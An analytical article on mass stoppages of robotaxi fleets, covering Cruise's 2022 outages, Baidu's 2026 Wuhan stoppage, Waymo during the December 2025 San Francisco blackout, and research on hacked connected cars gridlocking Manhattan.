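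The risk of a simultaneous failure depends mostly on when the trigger occurs. Tesla's fault was triggered when a car woke from sleep, and private owners wake their cars at different hours of the day. A robotaxi depot might wake several hundred cars before the morning rush. If a similar fault got through testing, all of them could start braking for no reason within the same hour, on the same few roads out of the depot.

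## Lost central service: Cruise in 2022 and 2023, Baidu in Wuhan in 2026

A faulty update puts a defect into each car, but cars can also stop together without a defect when they lose a server or mobile network they all rely on. Cruise's cars did this several times in San Francisco, first in May 2022, more than a year before the crash that ended its service. A lost connection is also one of two explanations for a larger stoppage in Wuhan, China, where about 100 or more of Baidu's robotaxis halted on the evening of 31 March 2026.

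### Cruise loses contact with its cars

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while the cars sat in the street. Staff could not see where the cars were or speak to the people in them, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). They also could not access the system that let remote operators steer a stopped car to the side of the road. That system presumably depended on the same connection. If so, the connection resembled Perrow's heat exchanger, because its failure both stopped the cars and removed the means of moving them.

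A Cruise spokesperson gave a milder account, saying the cars "were able to move over" using their fallback systems. She did not answer questions about several other occasions when Cruise cars had stopped in traffic. Some cars may have pulled over on 18 May while others stayed in their lanes.

Less than six weeks later, on the night of 28 June, nearly 60 cars across the city stopped over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server. As many as 20 stood at the corner of Gough and Fulton Streets for about two hours, according to an eyewitness in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022). Cruise recovered the cars partly through remote assistance and partly by sending people to fetch them, as S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* noted.

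Calvin Hu got stuck among another group of Cruise cars near Golden Gate Park that night. Two in front of him and one beside him did not move when the light turned green, and several more had stopped behind him by the time he thought of reversing. The cars also boxed in another driver and a bus for disabled passengers. Hu escaped by driving over the kerb of the median. Four Cruise cars had blocked the same junction one night in May.

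The repetition may not be a coincidence. WIRED reported that Cruise's cars generally avoided the busiest streets, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had one go at least 11 blocks out of its way, apparently to avoid them. Cars with the same software tend to take the same streets, so if they all stop at once, several may well be at the same junction, where the ones behind make it harder to get round the ones in front.

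An anonymous Cruise employee had written to the California Public Utilities Commission in May that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity", and that sometimes only a tow truck could recover them. The letter is weak evidence because it was anonymous, but two documented outages in such a short time are fairly consistent with it. California required companies to certify that they had a two-way link with each driverless car and its passengers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told WIRED that losing the link might breach Cruise's permits.

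In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district for about 15 minutes. Cruise said a music festival across the city had congested the mobile network and delayed its connection to the cars. If so, the servers and the cars were working, but people's phones had used up the network capacity between them. NHTSA had already opened an inquiry in December 2022 into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised in traffic.

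WIRED found that the 2022 outages caused inconvenience but apparently no injuries. Cruise was then running its public service only between 10 pm and 6 am, when there is less traffic to block.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs its robotaxis under the name Apollo Go. From 8:57 pm on 31 March, Wuhan police received repeated calls about Apollo Go cars that had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. Some were in the middle lane of the city's elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides.

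The number of cars that stopped is uncertain. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* quoted a traffic police officer as saying at least 100. A later article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put it at 80 to 100, and Carscoops (2026) at around 200. Estimates of the whole Wuhan fleet also differ. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) gave more than 1,000 cars, while the Hong Kong newspaper 星島頭條's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gave about 400. The share that stopped could be from about 8 percent to half.

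*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how one passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded when his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as under way, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. HK01 adds that the car drove itself to the shoulder at about 10 pm. Lorries were passing fast and Lu did not know where he could walk to, so he stayed inside until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 pm. Apollo Go offered him a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

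Another passenger's car warned her of a fault and told her not to open the door. It drove on for more than ten minutes and then stopped on an elevated road, where passing traffic police helped her out. One man's car stopped just after turning a corner, and a message on a screen said staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out by himself. Tech Brew reported that one student needed half an hour to reach anyone and that help never came.

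Police said nobody was hurt. There were several collisions, mostly because drivers behind the robotaxis could not stop in time. The driver of a Tank 300 off-road vehicle hit a robotaxi that had suddenly stopped, and the authorities later divided liability between the two sides, according to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026). The lack of injuries was probably due in large part to luck, since traffic moves fast on a ring road.

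Traffic police, transport officials and company staff dealt with the stopped cars and their passengers that night. ChinaEVHome reported that the cars were running normally again by the next morning, and an Apollo Go agent told Wang much the same. But on 1 April customer service confirmed that Apollo Go had suspended its whole Wuhan service, so any return was very short. In July most of the cars were still parked under covers in out-of-the-way lots. On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could call cars again in three of Wuhan's districts. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that users in one of them, Caidian, could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

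### What stopped the cars

The police gave only a preliminary cause, a "system failure", which could cover many kinds of fault. Apollo Go's customer service blamed the network, but EVMagz noted that Baidu had made no official statement on the cause.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that cars stopping simultaneously pointed to a breakdown in communication with the company's central system more than to a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网 later gave this as the cause without saying how it knew. By its account, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were.

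A very different explanation appeared at the end of April. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, summarising reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters, said that a preliminary investigation had ruled out outside interference and that Baidu's engineers had, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop on the spot and collect data. Carscoops attributes the same story to a single unnamed source.

The passengers' accounts do not settle which explanation is right. Lu's car eventually drove itself to the shoulder, so its sensors, steering and brakes were working, which fits either explanation. The woman's car displayed a warning for more than ten minutes before it stopped, and the man who got out at the corner said his car had been jerky from the start. A connection that gradually got worse would explain those details more easily than one sudden command. But a command sent to selected cars would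 explain why much of the fleet apparently kept going.

Both explanations could also be partly true. If a hundred cars began collecting data and sending it to the same servers, they might have overloaded the connection they needed to continue driving. Nobody has reported that this happened, and it is only one way to reconcile the accounts.

Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. In early September Baidu still had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily, and no official technical finding appears to have come out either. Several things remain unexplained:

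- If engineers sent the command, why did nothing prevent them from sending it to cars in moving traffic?
- If the cars lost their connection, why did so many stop in a lane when they could apparently still steer?
- Why did other cars in Wuhan keep running? Some were presumably parked or charging, but probably not all.
- Did the SOS calls fail because they used the same connection, or because too many passengers called at once? Some callers got through within seconds and others waited half an hour, which looks more like an overloaded service than a dead line.

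Without those answers, passengers in Wuhan cannot judge whether Baidu has fixed the fault. China's regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after the outage, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

### One stopped car and a hundred

Stopping is often reasonable for a single car on a city street, because other drivers can go round it and somebody can soon reach it. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who thought the designers of Apollo Go's safe stop might not have considered how it would affect traffic if many cars used it at once.

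Cars block lanes for longer when many stop at once, because recovery crews can't reach them all immediately. Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs 15 minutes to reach a car and move it. If 100 cars break down on different days, each blocks its lane for 15 minutes, for a total of 1,500 minutes. If all 100 stop at the same moment, each crew has to move ten cars in turn. The last cars are cleared after 150 minutes and the average car after 82.5, so the total is 8,250 minutes, five and a half times as long. The real total would be higher, because the crews would have to drive through the jams.

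More crews would shorten the queue, but they would have nothing to do on most days. Cars that can get out of the way by themselves are a cheaper solution. Zhu said that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over. A car that has lost only its connection can still drive itself, so it can slow down, signal, move across when there is a gap and stop on the shoulder. If the road has no shoulder, it can continue to the next exit.

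Pulling over is not always the better choice, however. It usually means changing lanes, which is dangerous if the car can no longer see properly or if its driving software is at fault. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was also pulling over. The safer response depends on what the car has lost, roughly as follows:

| What has gone wrong | What the car can still do | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
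| It has lost the mobile network or a server | Drive normally, but without remote help | Pull over, or leave a fast road first |
| One of several sensors has failed | Drive with a smaller safety margin | Slow down and pull over nearby |
| The driving software or main computer has failed | Perhaps only brake | Stop in its lane with hazard lights on |
| It has hit something that it cannot identify | Move, but without knowing what is under or beside it | Stay still until a person has checked |

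A car also has to identify which row applies. If its self-check reports only that something is wrong, a cautious designer will have it stop at once, and a lost phone signal may then leave it blocking a fast lane. Better diagnosis therefore helps a lot, even though it doesn't prevent the original failure.

A car that stops after one second without a signal will stop in every tunnel. If it can drive for a minute or two without contact, it will get through a tunnel or a short server restart without passengers noticing. Waiting longer before stopping is riskier in one way, because nobody can help if the car meets something it can't handle. But cars need help only now and then, so driving a few more minutes to reach a safe stopping place seems much less risky than standing in the middle lane of a ring road.

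Koopman had argued for something similar in October 2022 on his blog, Safe Autonomy: a driverless car should be able to complete a fallback entirely on its own and ask remote staff for help only once the situation is stable. A draft national standard that China completed in June 2026 would require much the same when communication is unreliable, according to 凤凰网.

### Two providers on one tower

A company can also try to make the connection itself more reliable, for instance by putting SIM cards from two mobile providers in each car. This helps less than it seems, because the providers may share equipment. Koopman notes that two providers may put their antennas on the same tower, keep their electronics in the same room at its base, and send their traffic through the same bundle of fibre-optic cable. He points to a video of a burning tower that collapsed with three rows of antennas on it, which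 suggests that three providers lost service together.

Suppose a car can connect through two networks, each unavailable 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each network's downtime comes from equipment they share, both are down together about 0.11 percent of the time, or nine and a half hours a year. That is about eleven times as long as with independent failures, but still much less than the more than 87 hours a year the car would be without a connection if it used only one network.

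Some failures affect all mobile networks, as when a festival crowd overloads them with phones from every provider. A second provider would also have done little for Cruise in 2022 if the server had failed, because both connections would have led to that server. To guard against a server failure, a company needs a second server, preferably in a different building and without the same untested software change. A cheaper protection is a car that can keep driving without a connection for long enough to park.

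### Failures of one shared part

Cruise's outages in 2022 were most likely ordinary component failures that affected many cars. The cars lost a server and then stopped. An engineer could have predicted that sequence, and could probably have found that the remote steering tool would fail too by listing what else used the server. The outages weren't accidents in Perrow's sense, because he required damage and no damage is known. The outage in Wuhan meets that requirement, since drivers ran into the stopped cars.

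If Baidu's cars lost their connection, the same verdict applies to Wuhan. If engineers told them to stop, perhaps nothing broke and the cars carried out the command. That would still not be a system accident, because anyone could foresee, without a theory of unexpected interactions, that a car ordered to stop on a fast road may be hit from behind. It would, however, reveal a gap in how a company protects its fleet, because a command could reach a hundred cars at once, as an update can, but without the precaution of trying it on one or two first. Only something like the overload described above, in which a harmless request for data disabled the link that the cars depended on, would come close to a system accident, and there is no evidence for it so far.

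The fleets are therefore nearer to Perrow's dam than to his nuclear plant, because their failures are easy to follow and hard to contain. But while nobody can hold back the water when a dam fails, a company can decide what its cars do when they lose contact. Engineers had already loosened the coupling a good deal by putting the driving loop inside each car, and a rule that stops the car in its lane whenever contact fails loses that advantage. A car that parks itself instead does not block an ambulance, though it still carries no passengers until the service returns.

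Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, told BBC News after the Wuhan outage that driverless technology might be safer on average than human drivers but could "still go wrong in completely new ways". He is right about roads, where a hundred drivers have never had a common reason to stop dead in moving traffic. Other forms of transport do have correlated failures. A signalling fault can stop every train on a line, and in 1991 lost telephone links disrupted hundreds of flights around New York. The Next Web, which quoted Stilgoe, therefore overstated the case when it claimed that this kind of failure has no analogue in conventional transport. But a stopped train stands on a track that its operator controls, usually with staff on board, whereas Lu sat alone between lanes of lorries whose drivers had no warning that his car would stop.

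## San Francisco, December 2025: a power cut overloads remote help

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions across the city. According to Waymo, its cars could still reach remote assistance, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Cruise's cars, by contrast, had stopped in 2022 because they lost contact with the company.

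### The afternoon and evening

The fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, as human drivers should. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance before it goes, and it stays where it is until it gets an answer.

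The times below come from three sources. Waymo (2026) answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) contains the city transport agency's reply on behalf of the emergency services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) includes the mayor's messages.

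| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights went dark |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reached the substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began calling cars back because its own depots had power cuts |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote assistance rose far above their usual level |
| 5:28 pm | Emergency staff asked Waymo to move a car that was holding up an ambulance |
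| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers asked Waymo to move a car blocking Grant Avenue, near a fire |
| 5:46 pm | Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire engine there |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city received more reports of trouble with robotaxis than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana told Lurie that all the locations he had listed were clear |

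Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The surge began at about sunset. Darkness may have made unlit junctions harder for the cars to interpret, but the company did not explain the timing. The backlog also doesn't explain the problem at the substation, where a car was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get in.

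The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient. At the Grant Avenue fire, a Waymo blocked one of the fire crews even though the city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called to have the car moved was still on hold ten minutes later.

Waymo has a separate hotline for emergency services, and dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, 911 was receiving about 40 percent more calls than on an average day. The large majority of those calls did not concern robotaxis, but waiting for Waymo left dispatchers less time for other work.

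Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the official summary by SFCTA, the county transport authority. This delay made the backlog worse, because dispatchers used the hotline to tell Waymo which stopped cars were holding up ambulances, and Waymo needed that information to decide which cars to move first.

Lurie bypassed the hotline by texting Mawakana directly. Perrow associated this kind of improvisation with loosely coupled systems, but a city cannot rely on its mayor to relay the location of each stopped car. The text messages suggest that, even with this direct contact, Waymo did not promptly tell him it had suspended service.

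### Cars, stops and retrievals

Several accounts of the blackout confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave the same figure. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops, but only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, an average of nearly two stops per car.

The Public Utilities Commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objected that the total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each case. Both points are fair, but even if each stop lasted only two minutes, the cars were stopped for a combined 53 hours.

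The true total is probably higher, but Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, it claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, but it disclosed the number three weeks later. Almost a year after the blackout, Hatlestad (2026) complained in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that the company still redacted the duration of stoppages in its regular reports to the state.

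More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most 64 ended with someone retrieving the car. This is consistent with the figures a Waymo spokesperson gave KQED, which were 62 retrievals by the company's crews or tow trucks and two by first responders. Some of these retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. But the city's records suggest that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

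In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo stressed that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is good evidence that they could usually handle one, since even if all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, there would have been more than four crossings for every stop. But a car that waits in a junction for five minutes, holding up the drivers behind it, and then crosses may still count as a success in that figure.

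The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks these figures are far too low, because its staff were busy keeping services running and had little time to file reports. The agency also acknowledged that it can be hard to separate the trouble caused by robotaxis from that caused by the power cut.

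In late 2026, Fast Company investigated the blackout using hundreds of pages of records from public agencies in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to a summary by the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocked a road at Alamo Square. The summary repeats the main figures in the official records: 31 calls, almost 1,600 stops and about 60 cars removed by hand. It also says Waymo suspended service because Lurie demanded it. The published texts do not contain that demand, but he and Mawakana also spoke by phone.

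### How the queue forms

Remote assistance works because cars rarely need it at the same time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. The example below uses that staffing figure, but the other numbers are illustrative because Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long a response takes.

If each answer takes one minute, 70 staff can answer 70 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour on average, the staff receive about 50 requests a minute. When the cars ask independently, that number varies from minute to minute by about seven either way (the square root of 50). A minute with 100 requests would practically never happen by chance. A standard formula for call centres shows that only about one request in 200 would have to wait, and those would wait about three seconds on average.

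If a blackout pushes the rate to 100 requests a minute, the staff still answer 70, so the queue grows by 30 every minute. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, although the staff have made no mistakes, and a new request will take about 13 minutes to reach the front (900 ÷ 70). An hour-long surge would raise the day's total requests by only about 4 percent, so a manager who looked at daily averages would see no shortage of staff.

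The queue also continues after the surge in requests ends. If requests fall back to 50 a minute after that half hour, the staff can clear only 20 more a minute than they receive, so the 900 waiting requests take another 45 minutes to clear. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars also remained on the streets after the suspension because they still had to park or drive back to their depots, often past more dark signals.

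The example is too simple in one respect. A stopped car presumably makes only one request at a time, so 829 cars could not have had 900 requests waiting. If instead 800 cars each need help every eight minutes while moving, they make 100 requests a minute at first, but the rate falls as more of them stop and wait. The queue levels off when 560 cars are moving, because they make 70 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. Of the other 240 cars, 70 are being helped and 170 are waiting about two and a half minutes each for help.

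So the queue stops growing only because nearly a third of the cars are standing still, many of them in junctions. Waits of that length would fit a day on which hundreds of cars stopped for at least two minutes and then drove on. This is weak evidence, because different assumed numbers could give a longer or shorter wait.

A real backlog could easily be worse. Remote workers may need longer to assess a dark junction full of confused drivers than an ordinary street. If each answer took 90 seconds instead of 60, the same 70 people could answer only about 47 requests a minute, too few even for the ordinary load in the example. Stopped robotaxis also cause traffic jams, which can lead to more requests for help.

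Answering requests in the order they arrive can waste effort too. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis that Saturday were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before another could move. If staff answer the third car in a line first, it still can't go anywhere. Stanford CIS suspected that such dependencies would be difficult for a remote-help system that treats each car as independent.

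### What Waymo told Congress

Most of what outsiders know about Waymo's remote staff comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven driverless vehicle companies on 3 February 2026. Waymo replied that it had four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of the agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines.

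Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote operators are on duty worldwide at any given time, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Waymo must therefore employ more than the 70 that KQED reported. The 70 on duty include a team based only in the United States that handles collisions and emergency services, and only that team could move a stopped car remotely. Fewer than 70 may therefore have been free to answer routine questions. The number working on the evening of 20 December is not public.

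These people serve the whole fleet, so a power cut in San Francisco could in principle make a car in Phoenix wait longer for an answer, unless Waymo reserves some staff for each city. The delay would then affect cars that share neither a road nor a power supply. No one has reported that this happened.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge in requests the companies' staff could handle.

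More of the report was about where the staff worked. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use remote workers overseas, and those workers needed a local driving licence but not an American one. At the March hearing, Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, answered that their location had made no difference in the blackout.

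Jain was probably right about the delays. A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and the US centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car has been waiting for several minutes. Lack of local knowledge is a better objection to using workers abroad, since someone who knows San Francisco might recognise sooner that a whole district had lost power, though a worker in Michigan might not know the city either.

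Jain also told the hearing that Waymo analyses demand closely and can add remote staff to match it. On 20 December it evidently did not add them fast enough. Waymo's representatives would not tell the supervisors how many people the company had since hired for such surges.

A driverless vehicle can be designed to get out of the way without help from shared remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if remote staff do not respond, for whatever reason, a truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora was describing its own design, however, and a freeway shoulder is easier to reach than an empty space at the kerb in the middle of a city. A Waymo at a dark signal might have to cross the junction where it needs help before it can park.

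### Waymo's correction and its critics

Waymo said its confirmation checks had outlived their purpose. It had introduced them "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there receive this information and ask for confirmation less often. It also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so that managers can act earlier.

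Reducing the number of requests is a sensible remedy. In the example above, cutting them by a third, from 100 a minute to 67, would end the backlog without extra workers. Hiring 30 more people would also work, but on an ordinary day half of the 100 workers would have nothing to do. Making fewer requests does mean that more cars will cross dark junctions without a human check. Those checks can be wrong, though. Markey's report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

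The correction is also fairly specific to blackouts. Marking a blackout on the map does not help a car that stops because of a flood, fallen masonry or a crowd. The alert, as Waymo describes it, counts requests about dead signals, so a different kind of surge might not set it off. The company told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by priority. Those changes could help in any emergency, but Waymo has given few details to judge them by.

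The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" messages directly, so cars would keep away without a phone call. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing.

Fortune reported that Koopman blamed Waymo's problems during the blackout on how it managed the fleet rather than on the driving software. The timing supports him. Lights had been going out since noon, five hours before the surge, and Waymo was already recalling cars at 3 pm because of its own power cuts. It had time to call in more staff or take most of the cars off the road. There had also been a warning about the hotline. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers had to call it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

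The distinction isn't entirely clear-cut, because engineers had written the rule that made a car stand in a junction until somebody answered its request for help. When only one car requests help, that rule is cautious and does little harm. A manager who knew of the rule should still have considered the fleet as a whole and asked what would happen if several hundred cars followed it in the same hour.

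*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Reuters analysis, reports that Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, wanted regulators to cover remote assistance and called for backup remote operations for large failures. A backup would have to start quickly. If 60 extra people had joined the 70 in the example after 15 minutes, 450 requests would have been waiting, and the larger team would have needed another 15 minutes to clear them. If the 60 had been ready when the surge began, there would have been no backlog.

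A backup centre at a second site protects against a power cut or network failure at the first, but it adds no capacity if its staff are already busy answering the same cars. Waymo has four centres and still had a backlog. The useful part of Cummings's proposal is the spare staff, who are expensive because they have to be paid even when they aren't needed.

Both professors also thought that companies should have to meet further permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to an extract from the same analysis in funkyweird's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Koopman called the blackout "just a shot across the bow" and warned that an earthquake would have been a problem. An earthquake could put out traffic lights, damage the mobile network and block roads at the same time, so cars would need more help while fewer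 of their requests got through. Waymo, however, told the Public Utilities Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address.

This stoppage comes closest so far to Perrow's idea of interacting failures. The only thing that broke at Waymo was the power at its depots. Its cautious rule for dark traffic signals, efficient staffing and large fleet were each reasonable, but together they filled junctions with waiting cars. The effect on the emergency hotline was even less obvious. But a big power cut in San Francisco was foreseeable, and anyone who compared the number of cars with the number of staff could have predicted the queue. The stoppages also caused no publicly known injury or damage, so this was not an accident by Perrow's definition.

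### The Fourth of July, 2026

After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio and Crissy Field, two parks beside the bridge. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to The Machine Record's incident entry *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. One car caught fire after driving over fireworks. Nobody reported an injury, and Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations.

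As in December, one outside event stopped many cars in the same place, and tow trucks had to fetch some of them. But there is no public evidence that remote assistance fell behind that night. A car in a solid traffic jam can't move even if remote staff answer it immediately, and the same jam would have held up human drivers.

Battery charge may be another limit that affects the whole fleet. A car stuck for hours uses up charge, and if its battery runs flat it needs a tow, however many remote staff are on duty. In December, Waymo's depots had lost power by about 3 pm, so a longer blackout might have left the fleet short of charge as well as remote help. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco now uses geofences, electronic boundaries that keep robotaxis out of an area, for large events. These stop the cars from adding to traffic jams, and they work for fireworks because the city knows the date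 in advance.

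## Attack on connected cars: the 2015 Jeep recall and a model of blocked streets

As far as outsiders know, power cuts, lost connections or mistakes caused the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan. An intruder could also stop a fleet on purpose by sending commands over the links that the company uses to update and control all its cars.

Random faults seldom affect many cars at once. Any injuries caused by Cruise's collision software, for example, would probably have come months apart. But a person who finds a security flaw can wait for the evening rush, or for a storm that is already keeping the remote staff busy, and then exploit it on every car that has it. Mileage without an incident is therefore poor evidence that a fleet is secure. Trying an update on a few cars first is also less useful against security flaws than against random faults, because a security flaw may cause no symptoms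 until somebody exploits it.

A deliberate stoppage isn't a system accident in Perrow's sense, because someone intended it. But how far it spreads still depends on how tightly the cars are coupled.

### The 2015 Jeep recall

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away. They could operate the radio, climate controls and brakes while the driver was helpless, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*. Matthews (2015) reported in *Jeep Hack* that Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days, under government pressure.

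The recall covered Jeep, Dodge, Ram and Chrysler models with radio units from one supplier, Harman International, according to *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*. A flaw in the radio's software could give an outsider access to some of the vehicle's controls. The route from the radio to the brakes is a fair example of interactive complexity, and it was present in 1.4 million vehicles because they shared the radio.

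Chrysler mailed owners a USB drive with corrected software, which they could also download or get from a dealer. The mobile network provider closed the open connection that had let the researchers in. In *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), a letter to Chrysler, NHTSA warned that the network change might not have covered every vehicle and did not block other ways in. The repairs took much longer. Chrysler had repaired 38 percent of the vehicles by late October 2015 and 80 percent by July 2016, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). The 2017 edition reports nearly 99 percent by July 2017, two years after the recall.

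Chrysler told NHTSA that it had not determined that the flaw was a safety defect, and NHTSA disagreed. The company had also stressed that nobody had unlawfully hacked one of its vehicles in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. NHTSA's position was better, because a flaw like this can cause no harm until somebody uses it on thousands of cars.

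### How many stopped cars would block Manhattan

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, the physicists Vivek, Yanni, Yunker and Silverberg (2019) asked how many cars an attacker would have to disable at once to stop traffic in Manhattan, whereas most discussion of car hacking concerned a single crash. They made no claim about how likely such an attack is.

The researchers first simulated one road with several lanes, using standard models of how drivers change speed and switch lanes. Some of the cars suddenly stopped at random positions and became obstacles. The researchers found they could use percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered pieces join up into something continuous, to predict whether traffic would halt. Here the pieces are stopped cars, and a road is blocked when they form a barrier across all its lanes. They then applied the result to Manhattan's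 street map, removed the blocked streets and checked whether drivers could still get from one part of the island to another.

The street network broke into separate pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. A simplified calculation shows why the number of lanes matters. If each car takes up 8 metres, 13 cars fill about 10.4 percent of the places in a lane. A 200-metre street has 25 places in each lane, and it is blocked if all the places side by side at any point are full:

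| Lanes | Chance of a block at 13 stopped cars per km of lane | Chance at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 | 24 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 3 | 3 percent | Under 0.01 percent |

The true chances are higher because staggered cars can also leave too little room to pass. Still, with a tenth as many stopped cars, the chance of blocking a two-lane street falls to roughly a ninetieth.

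The threshold is a density of disabled cars, so the share an attacker must disable depends on how many cars are on the road. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) says that disabling 20 percent of all cars at rush hour would break up the street network. Disabling 10 percent at rush hour, or 20 percent in ordinary daytime traffic, would leave the streets connected but too clogged for emergency vehicles to get through quickly. Thomas reports in *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt* that breaking up the network around midday would take about 30 percent. Silverberg acknowledged to her that this would be difficult, but pointed out that a few manufacturers make many of the city's cars.

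The 2015 Jeep recall covered about half a percent of the roughly 260 million vehicles registered in the United States that year, so the flaw would not have come close to blocking streets.

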